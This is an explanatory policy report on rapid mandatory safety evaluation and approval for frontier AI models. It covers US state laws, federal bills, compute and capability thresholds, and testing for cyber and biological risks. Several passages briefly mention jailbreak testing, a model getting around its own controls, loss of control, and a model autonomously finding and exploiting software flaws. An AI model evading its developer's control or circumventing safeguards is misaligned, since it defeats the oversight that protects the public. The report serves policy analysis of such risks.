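# Mandatory rapid safety evaluation and approval for AI systems above capability thresholds

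## What approval before release means

Under mandatory safety evaluation and approval, a developer may not release a new artificial intelligence (AI) model, or in some versions may not use it, until a public authority has tested it for danger and given permission. The rule applies only to models above a set threshold. Rapid versions aim to finish the review, which includes both the evaluation and the decision, in weeks. Medicines need similar approval before they can be sold. By December 2026, three US states had passed laws on the most advanced AI models. None of these laws requires approval, although a bill in the US Senate would.

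### The models and the tests

Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Developers train them on very broad data, and people can use the same model for writing, programming or chemistry. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from companies, universities and think tanks, reserves the term for highly capable models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It uses "could" because a regulator has to choose which models to examine before anyone knows what the examination will find. The definition excludes narrow systems, even harmful ones such as a drug-discovery program that researchers once set to search for poisons. That program found more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. The paper would leave such programs to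 more targeted rules, partly because the intent of whoever builds one is easier to establish.

Lawmakers need a quantity they can measure before testing starts, and most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute has generally produced a more capable model, and a developer can estimate the figure in advance. The state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The alternative is a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, measured by tests or estimated from a model's size, above which a model falls under the rule. A covered model is one that is subject to a particular law's duties.

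Evaluators run two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures how well a model can do dangerous tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or guiding a non-expert through making a pathogen. To find the most the model can do, testers improve the prompts, supply tools or train it further, which is called elicitation. A safeguard evaluation measures whether the protections around the model hold. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to act against its developer's restrictions, or check whether the model itself can get around its controls.

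Capability results and safeguard results are of little use without each other. A model with strong hacking ability and sturdy safeguards may be acceptable as an online service. The same model may not be acceptable with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, because users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), already treats capabilities and safeguards separately. It requires large developers to describe how they assess dangerous capabilities, how they apply mitigations, and how they use outsiders to assess whether the mitigations work.

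### From publication to permission

A state can place five main duties on a frontier developer, and each successive duty leaves the company less control over the decision to release.

The lightest duty is to publish a safety framework, a document in which the company explains how it measures and manages catastrophic risk. SB 53, the template for this duty, also requires a report on each new frontier model by the day of release that summarizes the risk assessments. The company must follow its own framework, which makes a voluntary promise legally binding. But the company writes the framework, and may change it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies by publishing a "barebones framework" in general terms.

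The next step is to require developers to notify the state. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in internal deployment, meaning the use of their models inside the company. The state learns more from these reports than from published documents, though it learns some of it only after the harm has occurred.

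Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act and their internal controls (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor reports whether the company did what the law and its framework require rather than testing its models, so a company with a dangerous model can pass if it followed its procedures. Bullock also expects auditors to compete to be the least trouble, because companies choose and pay them. Several federal proposals would use licensed bodies, called independent verification organizations, to reduce that problem.

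In a government test, public officials or people working for them examine the model itself. The existing American example is voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which certain developers share models with the federal government before release for national security and cybersecurity assessment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Even a compulsory test, on its own, leaves the developer free to release the model after a bad result.

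Approval removes that freedom. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff's bill, as the proposal that would require it for advanced models. The three state laws stop well short:

| Duty | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
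| Keep company details on file with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Undergo an outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Submit to a government test | No | No | No |
| Obtain approval before release | No | No | No |

New York requires a large developer to have a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its owners and its contacts, so the requirement amounts to registration rather than a permit. All three states let the company decide whether to release a model.

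### Approving a model and licensing a developer

People often use "licensing" for two different arrangements. Under approval, an authority examines one model and permits or refuses its release, much as a drug regulator decides on one medicine. A developer licence covers the company, as a banking licence does. To get one, a company might have to show that it can protect its models from theft, keeps a register of incidents and assesses risks before each training run. It could then release a series of models for as long as it kept the licence. Anderljung and colleagues noted that a state could license either the activity or the entity, at deployment, at development, or at both.

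Whether an authority licenses companies or approves individual models determines what it can catch. Licensing takes less time per release, but a well-run company can still produce a model with an ability nobody expected. Model approval is meant to catch such abilities, but it requires new work for every covered model. It also does little about models that a company doesn't release, which a licence could cover with rules on security and internal use. Refusing approval holds back one product, while revoking a licence can halt a business. Hashim and colleagues call the MONITOR Act a "licensing regime", but the permission they describe is for models rather than companies.

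### The dangers in view

Most proposals concern four dangers. All the state laws cover the first three, and they define catastrophic risk by a minimum scale of death, injury or property damage and a short list of causes. One cause is expert-level help in making a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another is a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a person directs with a model's help appears not to count. The laws also list a model evading the control of its developer or user, which is usually called loss of control.

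Automated AI research is the newest concern. If models can build their successors, progress could outpace the people meant to supervise it. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, a model trains a more powerful one by itself. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace such research, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November the revised FRONTIER Act, a House bill, added recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. Approval before release is poorly suited to this danger, because the research takes place inside the company and may not require a release.

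### Acting before or after

The usual alternative is to let companies release what they like and penalise them if they break a rule or cause harm. This works tolerably well when victims can trace the damage to the company, the company can pay for it, and the prospect of paying makes the company careful. It is poorly suited to catastrophes. New York's law treats property damage above a billion dollars from a single incident as catastrophic, but its highest penalty for a repeat violation is three million dollars, or 0.3 per cent of that sum. Lawsuits under other laws remain possible, but money cannot restore lives, and the damage from a large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay.

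Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for intervening early. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what it is releasing without intensive testing. Safeguards on a released model can fail because users keep looking for ways around them. Models also spread after release. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the files on several websites. No later order could have brought those copies back. This third reason seems the strongest, because it holds however diligent the authorities are after release.

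Another practical argument for an approval procedure is that governments without one may improvise. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 model off the public market. Bullock described the result as a de facto licensing regime, with no due process for the company.

The unpredictability of models is also a reason against testing them early, because users go on discovering abilities after release. Asking a language model to reason step by step, connecting it to a search engine or training it on specialised data can each raise its performance, and an evaluator who sees the model beforehand cannot try everything that millions of people will. Some dangers will therefore get through any approval process. Whether a request is harmful may also depend on context that nobody can see during development. Anderljung and colleagues accepted much of this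 and concluded that regulation should act during development, at deployment and afterwards. That is reasonable, but it means accepting that approval can stop the dangers testing can find without certifying that a model is safe.

The other main objection concerns the regulator. A rule written too early may lock in a poor understanding of the technology, burden research (including safety research) and favour the large companies that can afford to comply. An agency without enough experts of its own will depend on the companies it oversees. For these reasons, Anderljung and colleagues would limit licensing to the highest-risk activities, and they thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench ineffective policy and waiting may leave society exposed.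 SB 53 is meant to address this dilemma by making companies produce evidence first.

The part of this objection that treats the risks as hypothetical is now harder to maintain. Singer and colleagues report that models have since found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases. The doubt about competence remains. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, would probably do or supervise the evaluations. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on one proposed release gate, concludes that the gate would be binding only to the extent that CAISI's capacity allows.

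### From 2023 to December 2026

In 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. That July, Anderljung and colleagues, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, described licences for deploying frontier models, and possibly for developing them, as one option for governments. California's SB 1047 of 2024 was milder, with no general duty to obtain a permit. It would have required developers to assess risks and put safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audit, and banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025). It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. He convened a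 working group whose June 2025 report became the basis of the much narrower SB 53, a law that New York and Illinois then built on. Interest in stronger measures returned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to adopt binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluation. By 4 December Congress had before it three proposals that would each let the federal government block a dangerous model: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

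## Setting the threshold by training compute and company size

The European Union and the three US states sort models by training compute, and most of the American texts also consider how much the developer earns or spends. Companies already keep both figures, but neither measures how dangerous a model is, and training compute becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve.

### Counting the operations

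Developers estimate the training compute of a language model with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of words that the model reads. The six is a count of arithmetic steps. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

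6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, its open-weight model of 2024. That is above the 10^25 threshold at which European law presumes that a model carries systemic risk, but a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold at which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, so the compute formula should include only the parameters active for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, its training compute comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

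An inspector can check the answer using the cluster's records, without access to the model. For example, 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, together perform about 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second when running at 40 per cent of that peak. At that rate, the 3.6 × 10^25 run takes about 65 days and a 10^26 run about six months.

### Why legislators use compute

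A developer has to reserve chips and electricity months ahead, so the authority can learn about a large model before training ends, which makes a quick review easier. Calculating training compute also costs almost nothing, whereas a capability evaluation requires skilled staff and can end in a dispute over whether the testers tried hard enough.

Training costs also rise with compute. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million and 10^25 about $14 million. A threshold of 10^26 therefore exempts universities and most start-ups without a separate test of company size, but a threshold of 10^25 does not.

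The American figure dates from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the figure also appears in the US Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill led by Senator Mitt Romney that has since lapsed, and in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below. Anthropic (2026), in its proposed framework for governments, prefers the European figure of 10^25.

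| Text | Training compute | Company-size test | Changing the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Above 10^25 | None | European Commission, up or down |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Above 10^26 | For heavier duties: revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026: base tier | Above 10^26 | None | Commerce Department, up only |
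| FRONTIER Act, July 2026: large | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Commerce Department, up only |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026: very large | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months: revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Commerce Department, up only |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Above 10^25 | AI revenue above $500 million a year, or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | Yearly review by an agency |
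| Romney bill, 2024 (lapsed) | Above 10^26 | None | Congress, with advice at least every two years |

The FRONTIER Act figures come from the bill introduced in July, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Targeted News Service reports that Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow.

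The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the provider can contest this. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so notice may arrive before training ends. In the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as benchmark results and the number of business users. SB 53 and the two congressional bills give no one a comparable power, so a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 operations stays outside their rules until lawmakers amend the statute.

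### Tests of company size

Revenue tests spare small firms the paperwork, but they can also exempt a laboratory with wealthy backers and nothing to sell. Suppose such a laboratory spends $2 billion a year on AI research, has no revenue and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. California law would class it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would have no duty to publish a safety framework. Anthropic's test would cover it, because either high revenue or high spending is enough. The FRONTIER Act's upper tiers require both, so the laboratory would stay in the base tier, however much it spent, until its revenue over three years passed $50 million.

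The US House of Representatives bill defines AI spending more carefully. It counts spending whether the company expenses, capitalizes, deducts or amortizes it, so a developer cannot drop a tier by changing its bookkeeping. The bill also reapplies its test on the first day of every month. California's test is based on the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company can stay outside the heavier duties for many months.

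The bill is weaker on corporate groups. Developers must count their affiliates' revenue and spending, but the definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, which is probably a drafting slip. If the wording became law, a group could keep its revenue in one company and its training in another.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests making the company the main trigger. Rules would apply to developers whose spending on AI research exceeds a large sum, since much of the risk depends on how a company behaves across all its models. This works well for licensing developers but less well for approving models, because a spending test does not identify which of the company's models the authority should examine.

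A law can also require both tests, as Anthropic proposes, but it would then not cover a dangerous model from a small developer. Training with 10^25 operations costs perhaps $14 million, so many firms could exceed the compute threshold without coming near the revenue or spending threshold. Requiring both tests makes sense if only very large companies can build models with dangerous abilities, but the case for it weakens as those abilities get cheaper to develop.

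### How a fixed threshold drifts

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is close to a threefold fall each year. At exactly threefold, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 about 25 months later. A legislature that sets the threshold at 10^25 rather than 10^26 would therefore keep models with a given ability covered for about 25 months longer.

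The rate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues put the halving time between 5 and 14 months, so the two-year figure could be from 3.6 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that improvements tested individually on small models accounted for only a small part of the gain. Much of the rest appeared only at large scale and came mainly from the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models. If this is right, small models have improved more slowly than the average rate, and a threshold stays useful for longer. However, both studies measured general performance at predicting text, and ability in hacking or biology may improve at a different rate.

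A threshold that follows this drift has to move down, but under the US House of Representatives bill it can only move up. The bill would have a Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, set the thresholds to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of gains in algorithmic and hardware efficiency. Those gains are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the review every two years would consider only whether to raise the figures. The restriction protects companies from an agency that wants to widen its own reach. It also means Congress would have to pass a new law each time the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell below the threshold.

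Anthropic expects the fall and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense. Under the 2024 bill before the US Congress, the Commerce Secretary would have recommended changes to the threshold based on what models could do, and Congress would have decided whether to make them.

There is still a case for not lowering the threshold all the way as algorithms improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that better algorithms help the largest developers too, so new abilities tend to appear first in the models with the most compute and reach smaller developers later. A threshold near the frontier therefore lets the authority examine each new danger early and gives everyone else some time to prepare. This argument is persuasive for software flaws, which owners can patch in the interval, but less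 so for biological weapons because, as Anthropic notes, the stockpiles and surveillance systems needed for defence take years to build.

### Abilities that the count misses

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded, has weakened the link between training compute and ability. In January 2025 DeepSeek used it to turn V3 into R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. R1's total training compute is well below 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI (2025) estimated in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI had also produced a better model with less compute by putting more of its effort into later stages of training.

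SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both count computation used for reinforcement learning, which makes the total harder to calculate. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model generates 100 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from 10 trillion of them. The learning adds 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP and brings the total to 6 × 10^25. Generating all the attempts, at two operations per parameter per token, takes another 8 × 10^25, so the model exceeds 10^26 only if that computation counts. The July bill includes "computing for" reinforcement learning, which probably covers generating the attempts. It does not specify whether a developer must count the computation of a different model that wrote some of the training data. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines count computation spent on generating training data.

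Training compute thresholds do not count the compute a model uses while answering. A model can use this compute to get better results by reasoning at length, or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that rules tied to training compute become less effective as developers shift effort to this stage. Tools and better prompting can also improve a model's performance. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, expressed the benefits of such additions as the extra training compute needed to match them. Most were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could match one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 on the tasks concerned.

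Distillation transfers ability from a large model to a small one by training the small one on the large one's answers. DeepSeek did this with 800,000 examples, mostly from R1, and one of the resulting models, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the American threshold. New York's legislators recognized this problem, and the RAISE Act they passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the compute cost more than $5 million, far more than this example would need.

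The rules differ on when someone who fine-tunes another developer's model is covered. California covers only a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to exceed the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically uses less than one per cent of the original training compute, so almost nobody who modifies a model would take on those duties. By contrast, the 2024 bill before the US Congress treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model as its developer, with no exemption for small firms, so a student who adapted a covered open-weight model and put it online would have had to evaluate it and notify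 the government.

A developer might also split a training run, stopping at 9 × 10^25 operations and calling the next stage a new model. Cumulative counting prevents this if the authority can trace each model to its predecessor. It is less effective for several smaller models that work together as one system. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would cover such combinations. The Act defines a frontier model by capability instead of a fixed amount of compute, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*.

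A compute threshold can also miss specialised models. The Romney bill covered models designed for biology or chemistry, but only above the same 10^26 operations. Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. Its training took 2.2 × 10^24 operations, about 1/45 of the bill's threshold. Biden's order had set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered Evo 2.

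### Is a rough filter good enough?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the fullest case for using training compute. They accepted that it is an imperfect proxy for risk but argued that it is the best available first filter, because it correlates with capability, is known early and can be checked by outsiders. In their view, crossing the threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and the results should decide what the company must do.

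In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) responded to the policy more than to this defence of it, arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number to work. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later with less than a twentieth of the parameters. The gap in compute is smaller because Llama 3 8B was trained on far more text, but by the formula it still used only about a fifth as much. Hooker also objected that governments had given no scientific reason for their chosen figures, and that no model in public use in 2024 had reached 10^26. She recommended that any such thresholds legislators keep should adjust over time and combine compute with other measures of risk.

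The two sides agree that compute cannot show how dangerous a model is, but they disagree about how much harm misclassifying a model does. Heim and Koessler consider a harmless model above the threshold a small problem, since its developer mainly has to file a notice and have the model tested. Under an approval rule, the developer also has to wait for permission, so the mistake is more serious. Missing a dangerous model is worse under either kind of rule, because a model below the threshold may get no official examination.

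Events since 2024 have strengthened Hooker's argument about fixed numbers. R1 is the clearest case, and the growth of reinforcement learning has made a model's compute count easier to dispute. But no substitute has emerged that is as easy to measure and available before training ends. Governor Newsom's expert group concluded in 2025 that compute was the most attractive cost-based measure but worked best combined with others. This favours an approval rule that keeps compute as the trigger for early notice and adds powers to lower the figure and call in smaller models. The July FRONTIER Act has neither power.

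### How many models each threshold covers

The choice of threshold also sets the authority's workload. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, a level that GPT-4 had been the first to reach in 2023. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much compute the industry would devote to training and divided it among models in proportions drawn from earlier years. They gave 90 per cent ranges for the totals by the end of 2028:

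| Threshold | Models covered |
|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 in total |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 in total |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | 14 to 16 a year (median forecasts) |

Hardly any model had passed 10^26 before 2025, so the middle row works out to an average of 11 to 37 new models a year over four years. The later years would be much busier, because Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models over a fixed threshold to rise each year. There could be more reviews than models if each major update needs its own review. The forecast could also be too high if developers keep moving effort from training to run time.

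A relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run so far, would give an approval office a steadier caseload. But it would rise while the compute needed to reach dangerous abilities falls. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is covered. Once a rival trains a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 and the smaller model is no longer covered, although its abilities have not changed. Its developer could not have known at the start of training whether the model would need approval at the end.

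## Setting the threshold by what a model can do

A capability threshold applies to a model based on how it performs in a test, regardless of what it cost to train. It can therefore cover models that a compute threshold misses, such as R1 or a small model distilled from a dangerous one. But a developer can't check a model against a phrase like "able to help a novice make a biological weapon" before release unless someone has turned the phrase into a task and a score.

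### From a harm to a score

Whoever drafts the rule has five decisions to make, in this order:

1. which harm the rule should prevent, and how large it must be;
2. which ability would let someone cause that harm, who that person is, and what they could do without the model;
3. which task testers can safely run in place of the harmful act;
4. what score on the task shows that a model has the ability;
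5. how far below that score to put the legal cut-off, to allow for errors in the test and for abilities that users find later.

Most of the published work on these decisions comes from AI companies' safety frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people by the thousand, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development.

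A legislature that copied OpenAI's levels would adopt triggers designed for harm more than 100 times the $1 billion in damage in New York's RAISE Act.

### Cyberattack

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. OpenAI's concern at this level is a surge of ordinary attacks large enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. The concern at this level is that one person could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial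 systems.

Testers cannot let a model attack a power grid, so they need a substitute. OpenAI tested its Astra model on ExploitBench, in which a model builds exploits from known vulnerabilities. The results are easy to check because an exploit either works or fails, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can find the flaws itself. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), experts therefore also tested the model on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a web file, and in the operating system, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control.

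OpenAI drew its conclusion from all this evidence together, but a legal trigger needs a number, and that number depends on the size of the test. One of OpenAI's internal benchmarks contains 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, a browser component. Suppose an agency used a set of that size and decided that a model able to exploit half of all such flaws is dangerous. The model would score 10 on average, but its score would vary because some sets would suit it better than others. If each flaw counts as an independent trial, it would score 5 or less about 2 per cent of the time, so a cut-off of 6 would catch it about 98 per cent of the time. A much weaker model, able to exploit a fifth of such flaws, would also score at least 6 about 20 per cent of the time.

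The agency also has to allow for better tools and prompting after release. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound for this reason. If later tools could raise a model's success rate from 40 to 50 per cent, the agency has to catch it at 40, so the cut-off falls to 4. The weaker model would then reach it 59 per cent of the time. More tasks would reduce the sampling error, but they would not show how much later tools and prompting will improve the model.

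A company can also apply a margin by acting before it is sure that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It imposed stricter security at once and paused internal work that did not meet the new standard. It confirmed the designation on 1 September, so the extra protection began 25 days earlier than if it had waited for confirmation. A statute could build in the same margin by requiring full review unless tests rule out the relevant ability.

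### Biological weapons

OpenAI and Anthropic describe similar biological dangers but differ in the details. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and its table of thresholds has none for cyberattack.

| Ability | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Making known weapons | High: gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021 | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage |
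| Making new weapons | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat with no human involved | Gives a well-resourced team what it would otherwise need one of a few hundred leading specialists to provide |

The first row covers attacks by small groups using known agents. The second covers a disaster that could kill millions, and Anthropic uses COVID-19 as its measure of scale.

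Because no responsible tester would ask volunteers to make a pathogen, OpenAI instead asks the model questions written by specialists about the stages of making a biological weapon, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. It also tests whether the model can use relevant tools, such as online ordering. The link between the score and the harm is weaker than in the cyber tests, because a person still has to do the laboratory work. A model might answer every troubleshooting question correctly and still be of little use to someone who cannot keep a culture alive.

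An agency could start from the specialists' own scores. If they averaged 60 per cent on a question set, for example, it might treat that score as evidence of expert-level help and set the cut-off 15 points lower, at 45. The right margin depends on how well scores predict what novices achieve. One argument for a wide margin is that a pathogen cannot be recalled once released. OpenAI leaned towards caution in 2025, warning in June that its models were approaching its High capability level in biology and rating ChatGPT Agent at that level in July, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

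Anthropic has not fixed any scores in advance. It says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and it would rather have developers make a strong argument that their models are safe. This approach is sensible for a full review, where experts can weigh unusual evidence, but less suitable for triggering one, because a developer needs to know before launch whether it must wait for permission.

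Automated AI research is even harder to test for. One of OpenAI's indicators for its Critical threshold is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the rate of progress that could plausibly be due to automation. If effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would produce two years' growth in one year, or 81-fold. An official could confirm such an acceleration only from the company's research records, after the model had been speeding up the work for months.

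### Choosing the test

A trigger has to be quick and give the same result whoever applies it. Automated benchmarks come closest, since a computer can run and mark them in hours or days. Their main weakness is contamination, which occurs when the tasks or their solutions end up in the training data. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built the V8 set from more recently disclosed flaws. During that test Astra also found and used two zero-days. An agency would need a steady supply of new tasks and would have to keep them secret until it retired them.

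A controlled study of novices directly measures what the biological threshold describes. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how many complete a harmless laboratory task. If 10 per cent succeed without the model and the agency wants to detect an increase to 20 per cent, it needs about 200 people in each group under the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect). Detecting an increase to 30 per cent would take about 60 in each. Few developers could wait for 400 novices to finish weeks of laboratory work. The studies are more useful for setting the cut-off on a benchmark. If novices begin to benefit from models that score 45 per cent, the agency has a reason to put the cut-off there.

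Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get a model to do dangerous work, can reveal abilities that no benchmark tests, as the browser attack showed. But the results depend on which experts take part and how long they have. If two teams disagreed, the developer would have grounds to contest the trigger, so red-teaming belongs in the full review.

General indices avoid some of the problems of a single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks and is less likely to reach a ceiling. It also reflects gains from better training methods, which a compute count does not. But an agency could not tell from the index whether a model was strong in law or in virology, and a specialised DNA model such as Evo 2 would have no meaningful score. An index could replace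 or supplement compute as the first filter, but an agency would still need a separate test for each danger.

### How quickly a score ages

In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest in which players break into systems to find hidden text. By November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76 per cent, Axios reported. If an agency had set a cut-off of 50 per cent in August, nearly double GPT-5's score, a model would have exceeded it within about three months.

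OpenAI's models took only a little longer to reach the company's levels. In April 2025 the company judged that none of its models, even without safeguards, could pose severe risks in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. In February 2026 it deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and Astra reached Critical about seven months later. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had called the 2025 text's Critical level "extremely high" and its High level vague. It also warned that models might greatly strengthen human hackers before automating anything, which a threshold worded around automation would miss.

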